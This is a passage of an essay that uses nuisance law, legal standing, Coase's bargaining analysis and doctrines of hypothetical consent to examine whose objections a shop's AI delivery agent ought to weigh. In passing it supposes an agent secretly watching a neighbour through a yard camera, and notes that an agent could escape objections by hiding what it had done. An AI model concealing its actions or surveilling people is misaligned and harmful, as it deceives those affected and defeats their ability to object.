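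Chen (2026) argues in *The Unfinished Architecture of Private Nuisance* that the majority made the character of the area almost decisive. On this reading, a use that is ordinary in the area is lawful however much it disturbs people, while any other use is unlawful if it causes substantial interference. Chen's example is a motorboat club that gradually adds more boats. An earlier court could hold that some racing was acceptable and the extra noise was not, but the majority's test seems to require a single answer for all of it. This is a serious weakness for agents, which often increase an activity in small steps. Even if one lorry a night is ordinary on a street, an agent needs to be able to recognise that ten are too many.

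An agent could accept the majority's view of public benefit without adopting its rule about ordinary use. The woken neighbour is just as tired even if the rest of the street gets cheaper groceries. Similarly, the Southwark tenants had a reason to object to the noise even though the people making it had done nothing wrong.

### Latecomers and long silence

Mr Bridgman, the defendant in *Sturges*, was a confectioner who pounded ingredients in two large mortars in his kitchen. One had been in use for about 60 years and the other for more than 20. In 1873 his neighbour, Dr Sturges, built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, and the noise and vibration disturbed his work there. Bridgman argued that he had acquired a right to make the noise because nobody had stopped him for over 20 years.

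The court rejected this argument. Until Sturges built the room, the noise had not been a nuisance, so the law had given him and the previous owners no way to stop it. Their decades of silence therefore did not count as consent. In Thesiger's words, "an enjoyment which a man cannot prevent raises no presumption of consent or acquiescence". This is very close to premise 3 of the argument from the quiet log, that everyone who mattered could have complained.

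Being there first also did not help Bridgman. Someone who moves next to an existing nuisance, known as "coming to the nuisance", can generally still sue over it. Thesiger imagined a blacksmith who builds a forge far from any house. If being first gave the blacksmith a permanent right to make noise, he could restrict what his neighbours did with their land for ever, even though they had never had a chance to prevent it. A blacksmith can protect himself from future claims by buying enough land around the forge.

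The *Coventry* case concerned noise from a stadium in the Suffolk countryside, where speedway racing had begun soon after 1975, and from a motocross track behind it. In January 2006 Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields bought a bungalow about 560 metres from the stadium. By April they were complaining to the council about the noise. The couple who sold them the bungalow had lived there since 1984, and one of the couple, Mrs Relton, gave evidence for the racing operators. Lawrence and Shields still won. A previous resident's tolerance, even if sincere, did not remove the next resident's right to object.

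Lord Neuberger suggested an exception for cases where someone builds on their land or changes its use, and a neighbour's harmless activity becomes a nuisance as a result. The neighbour might then be protected from a claim if the activity was lawful and reasonable, affected only people's senses, and had not become worse. He did not need to decide the point, and Lord Leggatt left it open in *Fearn*. Chen thinks courts now need some version of the exception, because the majority in *Fearn* left them no other way to consider who was there first.

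Long use can create a right to make noise, called a right by prescription, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Coventry*. Someone claiming the right must have caused what would otherwise be a nuisance for at least 20 years, without force, secrecy or the neighbour's permission. The noise does not have to be continuous, but it must show the neighbour that someone is claiming a right, so that the neighbour can object before losing the right to do so. The racing operators failed because, according to the court's summary, they had not established that their activities had amounted to a nuisance for 20 years.

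The rule against secrecy would protect the neighbour who breathes the exhaust. In *Union Lighterage v London Graving Dock* (1902), a dock owner had supported the dock with rods that ran underground into a neighbour's land. The rods had been there for more than 20 years, but the owner had gained no right to keep them there, because a reasonably careful neighbour would have had no opportunity to discover them. An odourless gas or fuel in the soil is at least as hard to discover.

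If the woken neighbour tells the shop that it may deliver at night for now, that stops a prescriptive right from building up, and the neighbour can withdraw the permission later. Surprisingly, a neighbour who instead resents the lorries in silence for 20 years may lose the right to object. One defence of this rule is that the silent neighbour had 20 years to act.

### Stopping the lorries or paying for them

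When a court finds a nuisance, the remedy determines how much force the objection has. The court can grant an injunction ordering the defendant to stop or limit the activity, or it can let the activity continue and award damages instead. In England an injunction is the starting point, and defendants must show why they should pay damages instead. In *Coventry* the Supreme Court encouraged judges to consider damages more readily, including where an injunction would harm the public. Chen finds little sign that they have done so, except in disputes about access to light.

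The best-known American example is *Boomer v Atlantic Cement* (1970). A cement plant near Albany, New York, covered its neighbours' land with dust and shook their houses. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent harm to the neighbours' property came to $185,000. New York's highest court granted an injunction that would end once the company paid for that harm. Judge Jasen objected in dissent that the court was licensing a continuing wrong, and that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. The payment would also prevent later owners of the land from suing, although they would breathe the same dust.

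Two years later, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed generalized these remedies in a *Harvard Law Review* article. Under a *property rule*, others must get the right holder's agreement and pay whatever price the holder asks. Under a *liability rule*, others can override the right without agreement if they pay a price set by an outsider, usually a court. They also described *inalienable* rights, which people cannot sell.

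Calabresi and Melamed noticed that the law could also protect the polluter by a liability rule, so that the neighbours could stop the pollution only by compensating the polluter. An Arizona court did something similar in *Spur Industries v Del E. Webb* (1972). A developer had built a retirement town out towards an existing cattle feedlot, and the residents suffered from flies and smells. The court ordered the feedlot to move, even though the residents had come to the nuisance, and ordered the developer to pay for the move because it had brought them there.

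An agent chooses between these rules whenever it responds to an objection. If the shop's agent cancels the 2 a.m. lorry because the neighbour objects, it treats the neighbour's sleep as protected by a property rule. If it keeps the lorry and pays the neighbour £20 a night, it applies a liability rule. The payment is better than nothing, but in *Boomer* a court set the price after hearing both sides. The shop's agent would set it on behalf of its own employer, with instructions to keep costs low.

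### Bargaining, and people who cannot bargain

The economist Ronald Coase used the confectioner and the doctor as an example in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He pointed out that stopping the mortars to protect the doctor would harm the confectioner, though people usually describe only the harm to the doctor. The harm is reciprocal because it arises only when both want to use adjoining rooms in incompatible ways. Coase argued that if they could bargain at no cost, the noise would continue only if it was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, whoever had won in court.

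Suppose delivering at 2 a.m. saves the shop £30 a night.

| Value of a quiet night to the neighbour | If the neighbour has a right to quiet | If the shop has a right to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | The shop pays the neighbour between £20 and £30, and delivers at 2 a.m. | The neighbour will not pay the £30 it would take to stop the lorries, so they come at 2 a.m. |
| £50 | The shop will not pay £50, so it delivers at 7 a.m. | The neighbour pays the shop between £30 and £50, and it delivers at 7 a.m. |

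In each row, the legal right changes who pays but not when the lorries come. The bottom right cell holds only if the neighbour can afford to pay. A neighbour who would refuse £40 to give up a night's sleep may be unable to spend £40 a night to keep it, and then the legal right does affect when the lorries come.

Coase knew that bargaining has costs in practice, and he thought they might be high when smoke affects many people. If the shop needed all fifty neighbours to agree, each could hold out for most of the £30. Some people on the street face obstacles besides cost. The neighbour breathing the exhaust doesn't know there is anything to bargain about. The agent could tell them, but a shop with a legal right to emit the fumes would have a reason to keep quiet. The traveller can't negotiate before the lorries arrive, though they could claim payment after coming home.

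The children cannot bargain. Suppose mending the leaking fuel tank would cost £500 now and spare them £20,000 of harm. If the shop has a right to leak, nobody will offer it the £500 on their behalf, and it won't mend the tank. If the children have a right to clean soil, nobody can buy it from them, so the shop must mend the tank. Because no bargain can correct a badly assigned right, the result depends entirely on who holds it. An agent therefore can't leave such cases to negotiation or assume that silence means the parties are content.

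Lord Leggatt rejected the idea that courts should compare the usefulness of the two activities, which he noted some readers had attributed to Coase. Whether London needed sweets more than doctors would have been irrelevant in *Sturges*. But an agent can still use Coase's point about reciprocity as a reminder to look at what each side could change. Bridgman argued that the doctor could have built his consulting room with a separate wall. The shop might find that a quieter cooling unit is less of a burden than either the 7 a.m. deliveries or the lost sleep.

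### The ordinary person as a rule for agents

The ordinary-person test lets an agent estimate objections before anyone voices them. Before the first lorry, the agent could have worked out that most people would mind being woken at 2 a.m., and 60 days without complaints would then have barely changed that estimate. For the exhaust, the agent would need to imagine an ordinary person who also knows what is in the air. In the older nuisance cases, "sensible" discomfort means discomfort that people can perceive, and people may not notice an odourless gas even when it is dangerous.

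However, the test can miss harm to people who are disabled or ill. Suppose one person in 50 has a condition that makes the exhaust seriously dangerous at a level most people could safely breathe. If 120 people live on the street and their conditions are independent, the chance that at least one of them is in danger is 1 − 0.98^120, or about 91%. The agent could be right that the exhaust wouldn't harm an ordinary person and still be very likely to harm someone.

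The legal scholar Jacobus tenBroek, who was blind, argued in *The Right to Live in the World* (1966) that the law of civil wrongs should protect disabled people's right to take part in ordinary life. He was writing mostly about negligence, the law of careless injury, where judges had begun to do this. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across one end as a warning. John Haley, who was blind, missed the hammer with his stick, fell in and lost most of his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because about one Londoner in 500 was blind, so the board should have expected blind people to use the pavement. Rogers's sunstroke was much harder to foresee than a blind pedestrian, but Elliott knew about it once Rogers's doctor had told him.

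The courts' reasons for ignoring unusual sensitivity in nuisance cases do not apply well to agents. Knowlton feared that a business might become unlawful whenever a sick person moved in nearby. An agent that reschedules a lorry for a sick neighbour does not face that uncertainty, because it can change the schedule back when the neighbour recovers. Lord Leggatt's reason was that nuisance protects the usefulness of land, not the comfort of the particular people on it. But an agent has no reason to care more about the usefulness of a bedroom than about the person trying to sleep in it.

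Some people would exaggerate. If the agent gave way to everyone who claimed to be sensitive, the rival grocer could obstruct the deliveries by pretending to be sensitive to lorries. Knowlton quoted a New Jersey judge with a similar worry, in a case where a man objected to seeing an undertaker wash the boxes used for dead bodies. But the agent can ask for a doctor's note if a change would be expensive, and many changes would be cheap. Before the deliveries begin, the agent could use a leaflet to ask whether anyone on the street is ill, sleeps during the day or has trouble breathing. Someone who comes home from a night shift at 6 a.m. might even prefer the lorries to come at 2 a.m.

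## Standing: who may object, and whether it matters that they do not know

In *Hunter v Canary Wharf* (1997), residents of east London sued over dust from a new road and over a tower that had spoiled their television reception. The House of Lords confirmed that only people with rights in the land, such as owners and tenants, could sue in nuisance. Suppose the woken neighbour owns the house beside the shop's yard and lives there with a daughter. The neighbour can sue the shop over the noise, but the daughter cannot, although she loses just as much sleep.

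The daughter lacks legal standing, the right to bring a claim. If the shop's agent followed the courts' rule, it would leave her out. Whether it should follow that rule depends on why courts require standing.

### Injury, causation and redress

American federal courts use a three-part test to decide standing, which they usually take from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The person suing must have a concrete injury that affects them personally and has either happened or is about to happen. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a ruling in the person's favour must be likely to remedy the injury.

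The dispute was about the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to make sure the projects they fund are unlikely to endanger a threatened species' survival. The government decided that agencies need not consult wildlife officials about projects abroad, and a conservation group sued. Two of its members had travelled overseas to see endangered animals near American-backed projects and said they meant to go back, but neither had made definite plans. The Court held that their injury was not imminent. Justice Kennedy agreed, though he admitted it might seem trivial to ask them to buy airline tickets. Four justices also doubted that a ruling would help, because American aid paid for less than 10% of a project in Sri Lanka that might go ahead without it.

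A ticket would have made no difference to the animals and would hardly have changed how much the two women minded losing them. It would only have changed whether a court would hear their case. The shop's neighbour who is abroad would have a stronger claim to standing than the women did, because the neighbour has a house on the street and a date for coming home.

People who live close to a project can find it easier to sue. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a dam that the government plans to license without first studying its environmental effects. Someone living next to the site can sue over the missing study, even without showing that a study would change the decision, but someone living at the other end of the country can't.

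### Speaking for a valley

In 1969 the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, sued to stop a ski resort that Walt Disney Enterprises planned to build in Mineral King, a quiet valley in California. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can be an injury, even when many people share it, but required whoever sues to be "among the injured". The club lost by four votes to three because it had not claimed that its members ever went to the valley.

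Some members did visit the valley, as other conservation groups told the Court. The club had deliberately left their visits out of its complaint because it feared that a judge would weigh a few campers' private loss against the resort's public benefits and find for the resort. The Court replied that people who have standing because of their own injury may also argue for the public interest. The club then added its members' visits to the complaint. Disney never built the resort, and in 1978 Congress made the valley part of a national park.

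Justice Douglas, dissenting, wanted to let the valley sue in its own name. He pointed out that ships and companies already can, though they aren't people. He cited *Should Trees Have Standing?*, an article published that year by the legal scholar Christopher Stone. Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for rivers and forests, as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. The guardian could sue over damage to a river, the court would count the river's own losses as well as those of people who fish in it, and any money awarded would go towards restoring it.

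Stone answered the objection that nobody knows what a river wants by saying that he can tell his lawn needs water when it turns yellow. He added that government lawyers have a harder job working out what "the United States" wants. The philosopher Mark Sagoff replied that, after doing nothing for a billion years, Mineral King might like to host a ski resort. Stone's answer works when everyone agrees on what counts as damage, as they would about diesel in a trout stream, but it is less helpful when a guardian has to choose between the trout and a beaver dam.

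Douglas's dissent became a cornerstone of the movement for the rights of nature, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori groups with interests in the river. The Whanganui Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor, influenced the law at least as much as Stone did. A few days after the law passed, an Indian court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons too. Some state officials were to be the rivers' guardians, and the state government wanted to know whether they would have to pay for flood damage. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

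European countries have mostly widened access to the courts without making rivers legal persons. Under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty signed in 1998, people with a sufficient interest in a major project can challenge its approval in court. Environmental groups that meet their own country's requirements automatically have such an interest, so a group like the Sierra Club would not need to show that one of its members camps at the site. Countries can't make these requirements too strict. Sweden let only groups with at least 2,000 members appeal, which only two groups in the country had, until the EU's highest court rejected the rule in 2009.

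In *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), a British case about a road near Aberdeen, Lord Hope imagined an osprey whose route to its fishing loch is blocked by wind turbines. Even if the turbines affected nobody's property, the law would have to let somebody speak for the osprey, because it can't go to court itself.

### Why courts turn people away

Many of the reasons courts give for limiting standing concern how courts themselves should work. In *Lujan*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that protecting the public interest is the job of Congress and the President. If any citizen could sue over any breach of the law, unelected judges would supervise the whole executive. Kennedy added that people with something at stake give judges concrete facts to work with rather than an abstract debate. Courts also consider the number of cases they would have to hear. In *Sierra Club*, the Court saw no way to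 admit a large, respected club because it cared about the valley while refusing any small group or citizen who cared just as much.

These reasons mostly don't apply to the shop's agent. Giving some weight to the daughter's sleep takes no power from Congress. The agent can read a hundred emails in about a minute. And if it needs concrete facts about the noise, the daughter can supply them better than most people.

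The rules also vary between courts, which would be strange if they depended on whether a person had a real objection. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, note that American state courts do not have to follow the federal rules, so a state court might hear someone whom a federal court would turn away. The rules have also changed over time. Before the 1970s, federal judges generally looked for a violation of a legal right and did not require a separate injury. Elliot (2023), in *There's No Understanding Standing for Privacy*, describes an even looser approach in the 1940s, when a radio station could challenge a rival's licence on behalf of the public.

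Still, an agent that waited for every possible objector would never fill the shelves. Listening to everyone would also give influence to whoever had the most time to write, like the person who made most of the noise complaints to Denver's airport. The *Sierra Club* majority had a better reason than caseload for limiting standing. It wanted to leave the decision to sue, as far as possible, with people who have a direct stake in the result. Suppose the whole street has agreed to the night deliveries at a meeting, and a campaigner in another city writes to demand that the shop stop them. If the agent gave in, the campaigner would have overruled the people whose sleep was at issue. Even Lord Hope did not want to encourage busybodies. He thought that anyone speaking for the osprey should have a genuine interest in it and know something about the subject.

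This is a good argument for limiting who can make the agent stop and answer, but a weaker one for limiting whose interests the agent considers. If the campaigner's letter also mentions that the cooling unit seems to be leaking fuel, the agent should check the tank. The leak matters because of the people who will live beside the soil, regardless of who spotted it. The majority's approach also depends on people with a stake knowing that they have one, and it leaves nobody to make the decision if none of them knows.

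### A file nobody has read

The credit-reporting company TransUnion used to sell a service that checked people against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only names, not dates of birth. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car and learned from the dealer that he was on a "terrorist list". He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried similar alerts, and a jury awarded each of them about $7,300.

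In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the people whose credit files contained false alerts could not sue TransUnion for damages over them. Howe reports in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the company had sent the files of 1,853 people to businesses, and they could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their files in the period covered by the case. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. He also imagined a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which he thought gave her reason to celebrate rather than sue.

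The majority also counted it against the 6,332 that there was no evidence they even knew about the alerts. People who know that a company has labelled them as possible terrorists may suffer from the worry, but if the 6,332 had won, many would have learned of their injury only when the cheque arrived. TransUnion had sent letters about the alerts to everyone in the group, but, as Howe notes, only Ramirez had shown that he opened his.

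Solove and Citron object that people struggle to discover errors in their files, and that companies tend to ignore requests for corrections unless they fear a lawsuit. An error can also do damage without reaching a lender, since someone who knows about it may put off applying for a loan or a job until the company has fixed it. That harm is real, but it falls only on people who have found out. Solove and Citron make a stronger point when they note that the group was also suing over how TransUnion had told them about the alerts and their rights, because a company that explains things badly should not benefit from its customers' failure to understand.

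Even after the ruling, the 6,332 may have had something to object to. The majority assumed that TransUnion had broken the law. As Elliot explains, it also accepted that a risk of harm can be enough for an injunction, which prevents harm, even when it is not enough for damages, which compensate for harm already done. An agent deciding what to do next is in the position of a judge considering an injunction. Suppose the shop's agent has wrongly noted that a customer steals, and nobody has read the note. The customer still has an excellent reason to want it deleted before somebody does, and the agent loses nothing by deleting it.

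Sometimes the person doing the harm also keeps it secret. In *Clapper v Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the American government intercept international communications. Because such surveillance is secret, they could not prove that the government had intercepted theirs, and they lost by five votes to four. Less than four months later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, which revealed widespread surveillance under that law. *Privacy Standing* (Schwartz, 2024) argues that the leak entirely vindicated the dissenting judges, who had thought interception very likely. The leak did make the majority's doubts look strained, but it did not by itself show that the government had intercepted the challengers' communications.

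Schwartz prefers the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2021 let a Swedish organisation challenge the country's surveillance law even though the organisation was not the kind of target the law was written for. Requiring proof of surveillance would have made the law almost impossible to challenge. The same reasoning applies to the neighbour who breathes the exhaust. The shop has the readings and the neighbour doesn't, so it would be unfair for the agent to wait for proof from the neighbour.

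### When the clock starts

When deciding how long people have to sue, courts have been more lenient toward those who did not know they had been harmed. Time limits protect defendants from claims made after memories have faded and records have gone, but some illnesses take decades to appear.

The English steel workers in *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963) had breathed dust that slowly scarred their lungs. The House of Lords held that their time to sue had started when the damage occurred, before they could have discovered it, and had already run out. The judges made clear that they thought this unjust. The men lost partly because the Lords found that a man can have a serious injury without knowing it, a finding that would help other unaware people. If the men had not been harmed until they felt ill, their time to sue would not have started until then.

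Parliament changed the time limits the same year. Under the current English rules, a person generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, that they had a significant injury, what had caused it and who was responsible. Someone who suffers a harm learns roughly the same things before complaining about it.

American law made this allowance earlier for railway workers. Tom Urie had worked on steam locomotives for about 30 years, breathing dust from the sand that the railway used to help the wheels grip. He became too ill to work in 1940 and sued the following year. The railway argued that he must have had the disease for longer than the three years the law allowed for suing. In *Urie v Thompson* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hold his "blameless ignorance" against him. Lawyers call this the *discovery rule*.

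The discovery rule and *TransUnion* seem to conflict, yet both are part of American credit-reporting law. Since 2003, the statute Ramirez used has given people two years to sue from the day they discover a violation, but no more than five years after the violation. Congress therefore expected that people might not know what was in their files, and the Court later counted that lack of knowledge against them.

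The two can be partly reconciled. Someone who knows nothing about an alert can't be worried by it, but something a person doesn't know about can still scar their lungs. When an agent finds that somebody is unaware of a side effect, it can rule out distress, but it must still consider every other possible harm. The neighbour breathing the exhaust is in the same position as the steel workers. So is the customer with the false note, if the note might one day lead a guard to search his bag.

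### Wrongs that nobody discovers

The case is harder when the person will never find out and there are no other consequences. Suppose the camera in the shop's yard can see into a neighbour's bedroom. The agent watches for the light to go out before sending in the first lorry, then deletes the pictures. The neighbour sleeps soundly and never learns that the agent was watching.

Some philosophers hold that a life goes well or badly only because of how it feels from the inside. On their view, the camera has not harmed the neighbour. Thomas Nagel argued against this in *Death* (1970), using the example of a man whose friends betray and mock him behind his back but are polite to his face. Nagel thought that people who discover such a betrayal are unhappy because it was already bad for them to be betrayed.

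Defenders of the inside view can instead explain the unhappiness by saying that betrayal usually leads to bad experiences sooner or later, so people learn to dread it in itself. I doubt either side could prove its account by examples, since any realistic betrayal carries some risk of discovery.

The agent does not have to settle the matter, because people can have reason to object to something that does not harm them. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagined a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but you had the right to decide who slept there. The neighbour could object to the camera on the same grounds.

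There is also a practical reason to count wrongs that nobody discovers. An agent that ignored them could avoid objections by hiding what it had done, which is often easier than putting it right.

### Everyone affected

A simpler answer is that everyone the decision affects counts. Political philosophers call this the *all-affected principle* and use it mainly to decide who should have a vote. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that the principle includes far more people than its supporters tend to expect.

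A group can't decide its own membership by voting, because somebody first has to settle who votes. Goodin considered giving a vote to everyone whom the decision actually affects. But who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who they are. A vote for lorries at 2 a.m. affects people asleep near the yard, while a vote for 8 a.m. affects children walking to school. Giving a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect avoids this circularity, but the possible outcomes are almost endless. The shop's owner could sell up and give the money to a village in Mali, so the villagers have a stake in the decision not to. Goodin concluded that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical, he suggested that outsiders might instead have claims to compensation.

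Many people will take this as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick had already pointed out that when four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but none of them gets a vote on it. The shop's agent, however, only has to consider the villagers, not give them a vote. It can find that their stake in the delivery hour is close to nothing and move on. Goodin's point that the list of people affected depends on the options still applies. If the agent lists the people affected by a 2 a.m. delivery and then switches to 8 a.m., it will have left out the schoolchildren.

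Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, raise a similar worry about public-facing AI systems and ask whether everyone is now a stakeholder. They interviewed 12 people with indirect relationships to AI, including activists and people whose work supplies training data. They argue that people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have any real control. All 12 volunteered because they already knew they were involved, so this method could not have recruited people who don't know they are affected, such as the neighbour who breathes the exhaust.

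### Whose losses go into the sum

Economists also have to choose whose gains and losses to count when they add up a project's costs and benefits. In 1986 Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae borrowed the word "standing" for this choice. One of their hard cases was whether criminals should have standing. For example, if a new police patrol prevents thefts, an analyst has to decide whether to subtract what the thieves would have gained.

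The choice of whose objections count can matter more than any of the measurements. In 2017 the American government stopped counting most of the damage that its carbon emissions do abroad, and its estimate of the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The table shows the same exercise for one night of deliveries, with made-up figures.

| Person added to the sum | Gain or loss | Running total |
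|---|---|---|
| The owner | +£30 | +£30 |
| The woken neighbour | −£20 | +£10 |
| The neighbour who is abroad, once home | −£5 | +£5 |
| The neighbour breathing the exhaust | −£15 | −£10 |
| Children who will live beside the leak | −£25 | −£35 |

The deliveries are worthwhile if only the owner and the people who notice the noise have standing, but not if the neighbour who doesn't know about the exhaust also has standing.

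The rival grocer also has standing, but his objection makes little difference to the total. If he loses £40 of profit because customers now prefer the shop's fuller shelves, the shop gains much of what he loses, and the customers gain too. An agent that counted his loss would have to count those gains, which would roughly cancel it.

### Deciding before the system learns

Some researchers hope to avoid such choices by having an AI system learn what society values and act on that. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that this cannot work, because society has no single view to learn. The designer has to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find them out (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum holds that designers must make these decisions at the start rather than leave them to the system, because whatever it works out will depend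 on whom it began by consulting. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They want to arrive sooner, while almost everyone else would benefit from less pollution. In one study, the way a car was programmed changed its energy use per mile by 13%, which would add up to a lot across all the world's cars. By having the car learn only from its passengers, designers can leave out everyone else's interest in clean air without ever deciding that it is unimportant.

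Baum uses "standing" more narrowly than this discussion has so far. A person has it if the system takes account of their ethical views. Babies and ospreys have no ethical views, but both can be harmed. Even if everyone with ethical views had standing, the system would consider babies and ospreys only if those people cared about them. Parents usually care about their children, but Baum is less confident that people care enough about future generations. Writing the values in by hand instead of having the system learn them would not help, since the designer would still have to decide whose welfare those values covered.

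The choice of whose objections count is easy to miss. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views only implicitly or indirectly. The shop's complaints log does this too. Nobody at the shop decided to leave out the traveller, the neighbour breathing the exhaust and the children, but the owner's telephone line could record complaints only from people who knew they had something to complain about.

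Someone could also be dishonest in choosing whose objections count. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people may try to change the values that AI systems aggregate, for instance by influencing who counts. A shop owner who wanted few complaints logged could accept them only through the shop's loyalty app.

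## Acting for people who cannot be asked

The neighbour who is abroad will come home to the noise, so the shop's agent should consider their objection, but it has no way to find out what that objection is. This neighbour is an *absent party*, an existing person whom the agent affects but cannot reach before it acts.

The agent might try to work out what the traveller would have said. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that a person has not given but would give if asked under stated conditions. It differs from tacit consent, which the person has actually given.

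### An agreement that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that such agreements bind nobody. He was criticising John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice by arguing that rational people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The traveller might likewise have agreed to night deliveries if asked before leaving, with no idea how loud the lorries were, but that would not bind them once they had come home and heard one.

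Dworkin thought that talk of hypothetical agreement often stands in for another argument. Suppose poker players discover mid-hand that the pack is a card short, and one of them says that everybody would have agreed beforehand to abandon such a hand. The real argument is that abandoning it is fair, and the imagined agreement adds nothing of substance. So if an agent writes in its log that the traveller would have agreed, it should be able to replace that sentence with a reason, such as that the traveller's bedroom faces away from the yard.

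Dworkin allowed an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion. Even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and condemns the doctor, what he would have said at the time still helps to justify the treatment, and he lost nothing by not being asked.

This exception gives hypothetical consent a larger role than the poker game does. Suppose two unconscious patients have the same injuries and the same chance of survival, but one would welcome a transfusion and the other would refuse it. The doctor should treat them differently, solely because of what each would say. Fairness to a person who can't be asked therefore includes treating them according to their own values, and a good guess at their answer helps with that even though it binds nobody. But the guess has to be about the actual person,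 so an agent that replaces the traveller with an ideally rational neighbour can no longer rely on Dworkin's exception.

### What the law allows without asking

Doctors may generally give an unconscious patient urgent treatment without consent. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that this permission does not cover treatment the doctor knows the patient has refused in advance. Georgette Malette, a Jehovah's Witness, was seriously injured in a car accident in 1979. Dr Shulman judged that she needed blood to survive and gave it to her, although he knew she carried a card refusing transfusions under any circumstances. The court upheld a finding of battery and an award of $20,000 for mental distress.

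When a patient loses decision-making capacity for an extended period, a relative often decides for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, the relative should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision is the right one to follow. The factual question is hard, and the article cites a systematic review in which relatives and other surrogates got it wrong in about a third of cases. Under the *best interests* standard, the decision should instead rest on what is best for the patient's overall well-being. An agent that knows nothing about the traveller's values has little choice but to start with best interests.

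Property has its own doctrine, *negotiorum gestio*, a Roman-law term for managing another person's affairs without being asked. Lorenzen, in *The Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law*, traced it to an edict about people who had conducted lawsuits for absent friends. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, gives the example of someone who secures a dilapidated house while its owner is away. In legal systems that recognise the doctrine, the person who steps in, called the manager, must inform the owner and account for what they did. The manager can often recover expenses, but usually only if the work suited the owner's wishes and interests. According to Jansen, a careful but mistaken judgment of what the owner wanted has never been enough to recover expenses, so a manager who guesses wrong bears them.

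Louisiana, which inherited much of its private law from France and Spain, has a version that an agent could use almost unchanged. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 2292. Management of affairs; definition* (2025) covers a manager who acts to protect the owner's interests and reasonably believes the owner would approve. Under *Art. 2294. Duties of the manager; notice to the owner* (1995), the manager must give notice when circumstances call for it and then wait for the owner's directions, unless there is immediate danger.

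English and American law are less favourable to people who intervene unasked. Lorenzen wrote that someone who meddles in another's affairs there has to pay for any damage and usually gets nothing in return. Even lawyers who defend the civil-law doctrine have often limited it to preventing harm, because nobody needs to tolerate interventions that are "merely useful", as Jansen puts it. On this view, a neighbour may patch your roof before a storm but shouldn't repaint your door.

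These rules have similar limits. They apply only when waiting for the person would do harm or would never produce an answer. What the person is known to want overrides what most people would want. Someone who acts for an owner must also report back, and doctors should tell a patient who wakes up what they did.

The doctor, the relative and the manager in these rules all act for the absent person's benefit, but the shop's agent sends lorries past the traveller's house at night for the shop's benefit. A separate provision in the German Civil Code's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation* gives the owner claims against people who knowingly treat the owner's business as their own. So the agent can't use these doctrines to justify the deliveries, although it could use them to justify fixing a problem at the traveller's house.

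### Virtual bargaining

A more ambitious proposal would also let an agent act for its own principals, if everyone affected would have agreed. *Virtual bargaining* means working out what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat a real negotiation among everyone affected as the ideal, and other methods as approximations that use fewer resources.

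The methods differ in how the agent reaches an agreement and in what the agreement covers. The agent can consult real people, simulate them, or reuse the result of an earlier negotiation. The agreement can cover a single case, the weight given to each person's welfare, or a general rule. The table applies the nine combinations to the shop.

| What the parties settle | Real people negotiate | The agent simulates them | The agent reuses an earlier result |
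|---|---|---|---|
| This case | The street discusses next week's lorries | It works out which schedule everyone would accept | It copies what a similar street decided |
| How much each person counts | The street decides how to weigh sleep against cheaper food | It works out how little the neighbours would think it cared about them if it sent the lorries | It applies weights that people have already agreed, such as equal ones |
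| A general rule | The street agrees on "no lorries before seven" | It imagines every shop delivering at 2 a.m. | It follows "no lorries before seven" |

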